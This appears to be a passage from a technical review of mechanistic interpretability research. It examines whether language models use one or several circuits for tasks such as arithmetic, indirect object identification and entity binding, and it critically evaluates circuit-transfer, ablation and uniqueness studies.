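Reuse is hard to explain if the model has memorized each task separately, but it also fits the heuristics account. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama models mostly keep the same heuristic whether a sum appears in symbols, words or code. The 28 neurons are probably not the whole mechanism. The experimenters had to amplify their intervention tenfold to change the model's answer reliably, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* acknowledges that the wave features alone may not fully override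 later computation.

The accounts do disagree about how general the procedure is. If a model relies on separate heuristics, ablating the neurons for one should mainly harm the prompts that fit it, and the model should be less reliable on sums that few heuristics cover. If it uses a helix, changing the circle with a period of 10 should change the last digit in much the same way for all sums. Both accounts could be partly true, for instance if the helix works across the whole range of numbers but individual neurons correct its errors in particular places.

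Mistakes can also help test these accounts, though not always decisively. *Close enough?* describes a model of long addition in which noise sometimes disrupts carrying a 1 to the next digit, leaving one digit of the answer off by one. Losing the carry in 36 + 59 would give 85 instead of 95. A size estimate that is ten too low, combined with the correct last digit, would also give 85, so this error would fit both the digit-by-digit account and the account with two parallel paths. An answer of 94 or 96 would point more towards an imprecise circle for the last digit.

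The published names of two language models' algorithms are of little use for comparing the models unless researchers ran the same tests on both. Two models could add numbers in exactly the same way, yet one team could examine neurons in the first and report heuristics, while another could examine the internal state of the second and report a helix.

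## One task, different circuits for different prompts

When language models add numbers, different sums activate different neurons. This could mean that the model uses different mechanisms for different sums, or that it uses one mechanism on different numbers. The same question comes up when searches on different prompts for one task return different circuits. Three studies from 2026 examined such differences by varying prompt structure, task version and word frequency. Their conclusions partly conflict.

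### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. It needs only one run of the network and no altered version of the prompt.

The method works out why an attention head attends from one token, d, to another, s. Before normalization, the head's attention score for this pair is

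score = Σ σ_k × (x_d · u_k) × (v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens. The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k come from the head's weights, and the sum runs over all k. The head attends strongly when the two tokens have content along matching directions. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the score splits into one contribution for each pair of earlier component and direction.

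ACC++ subtracts these contributions in order of their estimated effect on the final attention weight, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues call the subtracted contributions signals. For indirect object identification (IOI), they set the threshold at 2.5 times an even share of the head's attention, which is about 0.17 for a head that can attend to 15 tokens. ACC++ traces backwards from the components that directly promote the answer, but it can't show what made an MLP block write a signal.

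### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In the ABBA order, the answer comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". In the BABA order, the repeated name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to". They then grouped the prompts whose circuits had the most connections and directions in common.

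In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that matched the name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the same prompts formed a larger number of small groups that matched the wording. Comparing the two networks separately on ABBA and BABA prompts would therefore match the groups in GPT-2 small, but it would split the wording groups in Pythia-160M and mix prompts from different ones.

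Franco and colleagues compared the most typical GPT-2 circuit from each group. Many signals were similar, but those that reach name mover head 9.9 at the last token had a negative similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. A language model then described each signal from texts in which it was strong. For the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads seem to mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which leads head 9.9 to "Kelly". This cue would not work in an ABBA prompt, where the answer is the first item. The signals there seem to reflect more general cues, such as words that mirror an earlier element.

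Franco and colleagues describe these as distinct mechanisms for finding the name, but the evidence is limited. They call the descriptions suggestive. In a larger automated test, only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that distinguished relevant texts from random ones.

A more basic problem is that a single mechanism would also send different signals for ABBA and BABA prompts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small mainly passes on the position where the repeated name first occurred. The repeated name comes first in BABA and second in ABBA, so the signal has to differ even if the steps are identical. An interchange intervention could help to settle whether the mechanism is the same. If both signals are values of one variable, inserting the ABBA signal into a BABA run should make the network choose the repeated name.

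In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared components but often used different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Transfer between versions of a task

Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit traced on one name order also works on the other. Rai and colleagues ran such transfer tests on 32 versions of four tasks. The IOI versions included passive sentences, sentences with three names, and sentences with letters in place of names ("Person X"). The entity binding versions varied the number of boxes and which box the question was about.

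For each version, they searched for a circuit containing 5% of the network's connections. They then tested it on other versions that differed in one respect, and measured how far it fell short of the circuit found on that version:

shortfall = f(circuit j on version j) − f(circuit i on version j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so a harder version doesn't produce a shortfall by itself. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor, which Rai and colleagues estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of versions across three models.

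| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In the other three tasks, 15 of the 35 pairs transfer in both directions.

One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for three names also worked on sentences with two names, where its faithfulness was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the two-name circuit. The two-name circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three names, compared with 0.98 for the three-name circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism includes the other, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. In this case,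 the model could be using one algorithm with an extra step for the third name.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two name orders, ABBA and BABA, also transfer well in only one direction. On BABA sentences, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. On ABBA sentences, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. A poor ABBA circuit doesn't seem to explain this, because a slower search that ablated each connection directly found one that scored 0.87 on ABBA sentences but still only 0.54 on BABA. The BABA circuit from that search scored above 0.9 on both.

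BABA sentences therefore seem to require something that ABBA sentences do not, which fits the extra "second item" signal that Franco and colleagues describe. The BABA circuit handles both orders, so two unrelated mechanisms are less likely. The ABBA circuit's shortfall on BABA sentences also varies between networks. With the faster search, it was 0.33 in GPT-2 small, 0.14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

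Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that transfer neither way as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs compare name prompts with letter prompts, whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction in every model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The letter prompts also end in "Person" instead of "to", so the model may be able to continue a repeated pattern in a way it can't with names.

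Some of the other failures are marginal. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth box fell 5.9 points short on questions about the fourth box, just above the noise floor of 5.3. That floor accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Repeating the search on the same version would give a somewhat different circuit, which could add to the shortfall.

In entity binding, the circuits changed gradually along the list. Qwen's circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. This fits a mixture of mechanisms whose proportions shift with position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, better than it fits a switch between two separate mechanisms.

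### Grouping prompts before the search

A single search on all the versions would hide these differences. This happened when Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with entity binding and found one circuit that was faithful to both tasks. Of that circuit's connections, 15% were shared only with the arithmetic circuit, 55% only with the entity binding circuit and 28% with both.

Uneven mixtures also worked. In GPT-2 small, once IOI made up 30% of a mixture with repeated sequences, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful to IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that covers both tasks. With a cruder search method, the circuit found on a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding.

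Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and then searching for a circuit for each group, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their method scores every connection separately for each prompt and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's list of connections to 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers. The algorithm doesn't use any information about which task or version a prompt comes from.

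This method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. For GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing only one task. The circuits found on the IOI groups were faithful to IOI but had faithfulness close to zero on nearly all the sequences, and the reverse was true for the sequence groups. When Rai and colleagues grouped the prompts at random instead, every circuit was moderately faithful to both tasks.

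The results within a single task were more mixed. For the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts ended up in a group dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits clearly divided the prompts by version in four of the seven pairs. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups by hand, because the automatic choice produced too many. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the right number, so the method is more useful for finding possible mechanisms to test than for counting them.

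### Different circuits for common and rare words

Different circuits for different groups of prompts could still carry out the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task, in which only word frequency varies. The network receives five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and it must produce the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a sequence come from a single band of frequency in the network's training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers ran three searches for each condition in each of the five Pythia models, which produced the 75 circuits.

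Most of the circuits' apparent specialization was noise from the search. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four larger models, and in the largest model, only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions. But of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87% to 93% turned up in just one of three repeat searches.

In functional tests, the circuits for different bands performed similarly. In the models above 70 million parameters, the circuits had an average accuracy of 88% to 96% on their own band and lost only 2 to 3 percentage points on the others. In these models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, a difference in structure with no matching difference in function. A smaller experiment on matching verbs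 to singular and plural subjects gave similar results.

Two of the paper's other results are weaker evidence than they seem. One is that connections specific to a band help other bands nearly as much as their own. The gains in this test equal the difference between the full circuit and the core that all five conditions share, but another analysis in the paper found that connections from a single condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every connection outside the core, including many that several bands share, which would make the high transfer less surprising.

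They also swapped the network's internal state at the last token between sequences from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the most effective swaps were in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the state may already contain the answer. These swaps show that the network represents the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but they don't establish whether it finds the answer in the same way.

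The circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In the verb task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. One-way transfer can therefore occur when two circuits follow the same rule and one is just more complete.

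### A control with two different rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on their two-rule task to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines the rule. Under one rule, the network must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it, and under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

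Seven networks learned both rules. To check that the rules depended on different parts of the network, the researchers ablated the attention heads in layers 1 to 3, which should damage only the copying, and then the MLP blocks in the same layers, which should damage only the memorized answers. Six networks passed this check, and they ran the usual search and transfer tests on those six.

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
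|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy after transfer | nearly 100% | 58% |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect two mechanisms that use different parts. But this is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this case doesn't show whether the tests would find competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

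### Keeping components or connections

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those that the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In the largest model, the core that appeared in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% when they kept only its connections, and 85 percentage points more when they kept all the outgoing connections of the same components.

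Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. If a comparison restores all the connections, both circuits become nearly the same network, so each will appear to work on the other's inputs. Rai and colleagues kept only selected connections, so this problem doesn't explain the transfers they found.

The choice of unit also affects how consistent a network seems from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani found a median of 88.6% for recurring components, which would fit a network with either one mechanism or two. If half the prompts used one route and half used another, every component of both routes would appear in half of the circuits and count as recurring. With a stricter requirement that a component appear in every prompt's circuit, the average fell to 38.5%.

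The 3.9% figure for single neurons is also weak evidence that a network uses many mechanisms for one task. Neurons often respond to particular words or numbers, so a single procedure would activate different neurons for different prompts. Li and Subramani also tried learned features, which researchers extract from a network's activity in the hope that each stands for one concept. In Gemma-2-2B, these features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

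### What a transfer test can show

All three studies could be right about their own prompts, since much of their disagreement comes from what they varied. Changing how common the words are doesn't alter the copying rule or the prompt's layout, so there is little reason to expect the network to use another mechanism. Reordering the names moves the answer to a different position in the prompt, and adding a third name gives the network more information to track.

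They also measured different things. A transfer test keeps or removes connections, but it doesn't examine what those connections carry. If head 9.9 receives different signals over the same connections in ABBA and BABA sentences, the circuits could transfer perfectly while the signals differ. Each result of a transfer test therefore has more than one explanation:

| Result | With one mechanism | With two mechanisms |
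|---|---|---|
| Works both ways | Both searches found it | Each circuit contains both, or they share connections |
| Works one way | One version needs an extra step, or one circuit is more complete | One circuit contains both |
| Fails both ways | Each circuit lacks parts that the other version needs | The versions depend on different parts |

The size of a circuit also affects how well it transfers. A circuit containing the whole network would transfer to everything, and a very small one might fail even on new prompts of the same kind. A fair test needs circuits that work well on their own kind of prompt. It also needs repeated searches to show how much the circuits vary by chance.

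If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, that is the best evidence that the mechanisms differ, but it doesn't show that the algorithms differ. GPT-2 small could use different heads for names and letters but still follow the same steps for both: collect the candidates, discard the repeated one and output the other. To show that the algorithms differ, researchers would need to identify the intermediate variables and test them with interchange interventions.

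Success is also weaker evidence when it refers only to average accuracy. For Pythia models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got an input right in 78% to 93% of cases. This is close to what chance would produce, since two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of inputs if each were right 88% of the time, and on about 92% if each were right 96% of the time.

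*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found in one model for one task. It varied the ablation method, altered inputs, circuit size and prompt wording, using reasonable choices from published work. The circuits shared more components than random circuits of the same size, but their behavior agreed little more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Circuits from the same network can therefore have similar average scores but succeed and fail on different inputs.

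## Several nearly separate circuits that each perform the task

The studies so far found different circuits for one task as a side effect of other choices. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for them deliberately. They found two circuits in GPT-2 small that share few connections, yet each solves indirect object identification (IOI) perfectly on its own. They conclude that no single part of the network is responsible for the task. Whether this means the network has many mechanisms depends on what these circuits do when the whole network is running.

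### Penalising overlap between searches

The search gives every connection e an adjustable number l_e, which a function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1. The higher the value, the more likely the search is to keep the connection. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise

loss = fidelity + λ_s × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λ_o × overlap

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers and the sparsity term penalises large circuits. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. Chen and colleagues added the last term:

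overlap = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the connections that an earlier circuit used

Here |E| is the number of connections in the whole network. Reusing a connection is therefore penalized, and the search will do it only if it helps enough with the other goals.

To test a circuit, they set all connections outside it to zero and measured how often the right name scored higher than the repeated one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. They call a circuit that works with those connections set to zero a sheaf.

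| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 (3.6% of the network) | 1,289 (4.0%) |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies of at least 91%.

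The IOI pair had the lowest overlap of any pair found. Circuits from two searches without the penalty overlapped by 18.5%. A and B are separate only in their connections, which link largely the same components in different ways. Each circuit uses about 70% of the network's components, and the two share 64% of the components that appear in either, compared with about 54% for random selections of the same size.

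### Twenty circuits with a common core

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits had an average of 929 connections and an accuracy of 99.6%. With each new circuit, the number of connections common to all of them fell and the number used by at least one rose:

| Circuits found | Common to all | Used by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
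| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

An intersection can only shrink as circuits are added, and a union can only grow, so the shrinking intersection they cite is not in itself evidence that the searches fail to converge on a common core. A better comparison is with 20 random circuits of the same size, which would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20 and would use about 14,300 distinct connections in total. The real circuits use about half as many, even though the search penalised overlap.

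The 11 common connections also matter a great deal. On their own, they got more than 90% of IOI prompts right.

The circuits vary more when the search uses a looser definition of success. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the network's probabilities for every word. Some of the variety therefore comes from a lenient test, which many circuits can pass without matching the network closely.

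The overlap between circuits also depends on the type of ablation. Runs of a third method differed only in the order in which the search examined the heads within each layer. With zero ablation, the connections common to all runs made up 14% of an average circuit. When the removed connections carried values from another input instead, the common connections made up 49%.

### The three-connection circuit

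Chen and colleagues found that a circuit made of only three of the 11 common connections still got 86.7% of prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to attention head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name. The wiring suggests why it has the opposite effect here. The circuit keeps the connection that supplies the content the head copies, but sets to zero all those that determine where it attends. The head should therefore spread its attention evenly over the sentence and lower the score of every word in it. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" should fall about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

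If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a method the intact network doesn't use, relying on a head that normally works against the right answer. So a circuit that can perform the task in isolation may not show how the full network performs it.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one from the intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below chance, although more than 32,000 other connections remained. The size of this drop is hard to explain because the three connections form a chain, which a single cut should already break. Head 10.7 and the first MLP block also feed other components, so the damage may spread through those.

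Circuits for the full task depend on the three connections as well. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, IOI circuits averaged only 52.3% accuracy. They found good circuits without these connections only when they searched separately on the two name orders, ABBA and BABA. They treat this as evidence that other mechanisms can replace the core. However, a circuit for one order could succeed by always outputting the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated.

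### Whether the intact network uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from the backup name movers because all of their circuits are active in normal operation, whereas backup heads contribute little until other heads fail. They therefore regard their finding as a more fundamental challenge to the idea that each task has one mechanism.

The paper's figures allow a partial test of whether circuit B is an independent mechanism. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, but the network's accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B were independent, the network should still do fairly well, as GPT-2 small does after losing its name movers.

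The 96 missing connections might be essential to B, which would make the two circuits less separate than their overlap suggests. The completeness term also favours circuits whose removal breaks the network, so the search would tend to reject a circuit that has a working substitute.

Another possibility is that both circuits contribute to one sum that also contains opposing terms. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 5. The results would then be:

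| What is running | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | Right |
| A alone | 3 | Right |
| B alone | 3 | Right |
| Network without A | 3 − 5 = −2 | Wrong |
| Network without B | 3 − 5 = −2 | Wrong |

Each circuit is sufficient when isolated, but removing either one from the whole network makes it fail. In this example, Chen and colleagues would be right that both circuits are active in normal operation, but wrong that each independently supports the task. The measured accuracy after removing either circuit is close to chance rather than zero, which could happen if the circuits' contributions vary from prompt to prompt.

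Zero ablation also complicates matters by removing constant signals. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely changed between questions. Some of the connections in A and B could likewise supply a constant signal that the rest of the circuit needs.

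### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition), so many different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same output.

Their proof treats a circuit's effect as the sum of a fixed contribution from each connection. It divides the space of possible outputs into small boxes and compares the number of boxes with the number of circuits. If

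C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

then at least two circuits must fall into the same box. C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s connections from E. B is the largest effect that one connection has on any score, δ is the width of a box, and D is the number of scores, counted over all prompts. Two circuits in the same box differ by at most δ on every score. With enough circuits per box, at least two of them must also have a low overlap.

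The last step uses the margin γ, the smallest lead that the network's chosen answer has over any other. If a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, it can't change the answer.

The proof relies on strong assumptions, because it requires contributions to add up without affecting each other and leaves out normalisation. In GPT-2 small, later heads change what they contribute when earlier ones are missing, so additivity fails in the cases where backups matter. It should fail even more when a test removes 96% of the connections.

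The counting argument also shows only that two circuits behave like each other, and both could be equally bad at the task. The claim that they behave like the full network is a separate assumption, so the proof doesn't establish that faithful circuits exist.

The inequality can also be hard to satisfy. The proof counts one contribution per attention head and MLP block, which gives 156 for GPT-2 small and fewer than 2^156 circuits. With the scores of two names on 100 prompts, D is 200, and even two boxes per score make 2^200 boxes, which is more than the number of circuits. The experiments divide the network into about 32,500 connections, which allows far more circuits and therefore far more possible coincidences.

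Where the argument applies, it applies to large sums in general. A network that ran a single algorithm through thousands of small contributions would also contain many subsets of those contributions with similar totals, so the theory predicts many circuits whether or not the network has many mechanisms.

### Several algorithms for one small network

Searches in language models can only sample the possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate in their tiny XOR network, and they still found no unique explanation, whether they first found circuits and then interpreted them or started from an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it.

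More than one algorithm can fit a network even when it has only one route to the answer. Suppose neuron N1 is 1 if at least one input is 1, neuron N2 is 1 only if both are, and the network answers "true" when N1 − N2 is above 0.5. One algorithm that fits this network computes "either" and "both", then answers "true" if the first holds and the second doesn't. Another counts the ones by adding N1 and N2, then checks whether there is exactly one.

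To test the first algorithm, a researcher can replace either neuron's value with its value on another input. If N1 becomes 0 while N2 is 1, a combination that no real input produces, the algorithm and the network both output "false". To test the second, the researcher replaces both neurons' values together, which replaces the count. The outputs again always match, so both algorithms correctly describe the same two neurons.

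Comparing outputs is not enough to choose between circuits, even with inputs far outside the training data, according to *how far can observation take us*, a post in a series on this problem.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) studies when small networks have many equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks tended to have a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Because the number of circuits can rise while the number of pathways falls, counting circuits is a poor way to measure how many mechanisms a network has.

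### Neuron groups and the model's confidence

Yavuz applied exhaustive testing to language models by limiting it to small groups of neurons. The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

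The same kind of replacement changed the preferred answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group and found that replacing between one and eight neurons was enough to change it, depending on the question and the model.

In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model's confidence was low. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results and describes the comparison as exploratory.

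The pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, though somewhat smaller. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.5, any six neurons are enough to reverse the answer, so the 12 can be split into two separate sets that each do it. If the lead is 4, reversing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but only the first seems to have alternative mechanisms.

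This matters for Chen and colleagues' circuits too, because that study also judged success by which name scored higher. A test that measures how much higher it scored would be less likely to count two partial contributions as two complete mechanisms. Yavuz's groups are neurons that can change the answer, not circuits that perform the task, and values from unrelated questions also disrupted the answer.

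### Circuits that make different mistakes

*Explanation Multiplicity* tried 15,840 combinations of analysis settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, even though overlap was not penalized. There was also almost no agreement between circuits in which prompts they succeeded and failed on. Circuits that were different descriptions of one mechanism would be expected to agree.

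Differences in size account for much of the low overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 lies inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. The smallest circuits were also right only about half the time, so many of them didn't perform the task at all, and the differences between them are weak evidence about the network.

The larger circuits, which are more informative, were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of prompts, but their few mistakes were still almost unrelated. They are not interchangeable, although they could still share a mechanism if each lacks a different part of it. Comparing mistakes would reveal little about circuits A and B, which make none on these prompts. Comparing how strongly each favors the right name on every prompt would be more useful.

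### Looking for a second circuit after removing the first

Removing a circuit from the network and searching again is a more direct way to look for alternatives. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) reports doing this for a task about living and non-living things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". They measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

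Circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. Searches on three different samples of sentences gave very similar circuits, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1. After a model's circuit was removed, the best circuit that a new search found in the rest of the model had a faithfulness below 0.001 in all four models.

In another test, they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, which reduced the whole network's faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. No other set of 20 that they tried reduced it below 0.58. A new search again found nothing useful.

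The result is good evidence against a backup that takes over automatically, since the damaged networks no longer did the task. It is weaker evidence against circuits like A and B, because GPT-2 small also fails at IOI without circuit A, even though most of circuit B is still there. A search can find such a circuit only if it leaves out the parts that work against it. Punzo and colleagues ranked connections by the size of their effect, whether it helped or harmed, so their search could easily have kept those parts. They acknowledge that a different search goal or a much larger set of connections might reveal a backup.

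Which connections are removed also matters. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the verb, and one of the most important connections in these circuits carries the input to the first MLP block. Replacing that input with the one from the other sentence gives later layers the wrong verb. If several mechanisms used that information, they would all fail together, so the test could miss that they are separate.

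### Redundancy, degeneracy and surplus descriptions

Non-uniqueness is a property of explanations, so a network can have several explanations without having redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms are redundant, the full network should keep working when either one is removed and fail when both are. The name movers and their backups come fairly close to this pattern. Circuits A and B do not, because removing either one reduces the network to chance performance. The two algorithms for the XOR example aren't redundant either, since they describe the same neurons and would fail together.

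Biologists further distinguish redundancy from degeneracy in systems that do have spare capacity, a distinction Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out in a 2001 review. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, defines redundancy as having identical parts with identical functions, and degeneracy as having parts whose functions only partly overlap. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with two engines, which has redundancy, and a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy.

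Most of the spare capacity in the networks described so far seems to come from different mechanisms that can do the same job, rather than from duplicates of one mechanism. The lexical and positional mechanisms for entity binding usually give the same answer, but the positional one becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. Even the backup name movers are not exact copies of the heads they replace, since some of them attend to both names.

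The distinction affects which tests are useful. Identical parts would succeed and fail on the same inputs, so only ablation could reveal that there are two. Degenerate parts should also differ on some inputs without any ablation, just as sails fail when the wind drops but oars still work. Circuits A and B could next be tested on sentences with three names, or with both names repeated. If one circuit failed where the other succeeded, they would at least be computing different things, although only experiments on the intact network could show whether it uses both.

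## Comparing indirect object identification across networks

Researchers have traced indirect object identification (IOI) in many networks besides GPT-2 small, so it is a good task for judging whether different networks use the same algorithm. Early studies compared circuits by hand and concluded that the algorithm was much the same in each network. Two papers from 2026 use measurements instead, and both find differences.

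### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the path patching analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 small. The model ranked the right name above the other one in all 1,000 of their sentences. They found the same sequence of heads as in GPT-2 small, ending with mover heads that copy the remaining name.

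The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, but negative head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong name, which helps the model. This head affects the logit difference more than any other head does. It also depends on a mostly different set of earlier heads than the mover heads do.

A network can reach the right answer by lowering the score for "John", without copying "Mary". GPT-2 medium may therefore add the effects of copying and suppression, whereas GPT-2 small relies mainly on copying. Both networks fit the description "collect the names, discard the repeated one, output the other", so they use the same algorithm at that level of detail, but the description leaves out how much each mechanism contributes.

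Merullo and colleagues apply a similarly broad standard to two tasks in one network, calling the two processes remarkably similar. GPT-2 medium uses 25 of its 32 most important heads for both IOI and questions about the color of an object in a list. In IOI, a repeated word directs the mover heads' attention away from certain positions, while in the color task it directs their attention toward them. Under a stricter definition, copying the item that goes with a match and copying the item that has no match are different algorithms.

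### Pythia over training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether the algorithm stays the same as a network trains. They traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training.

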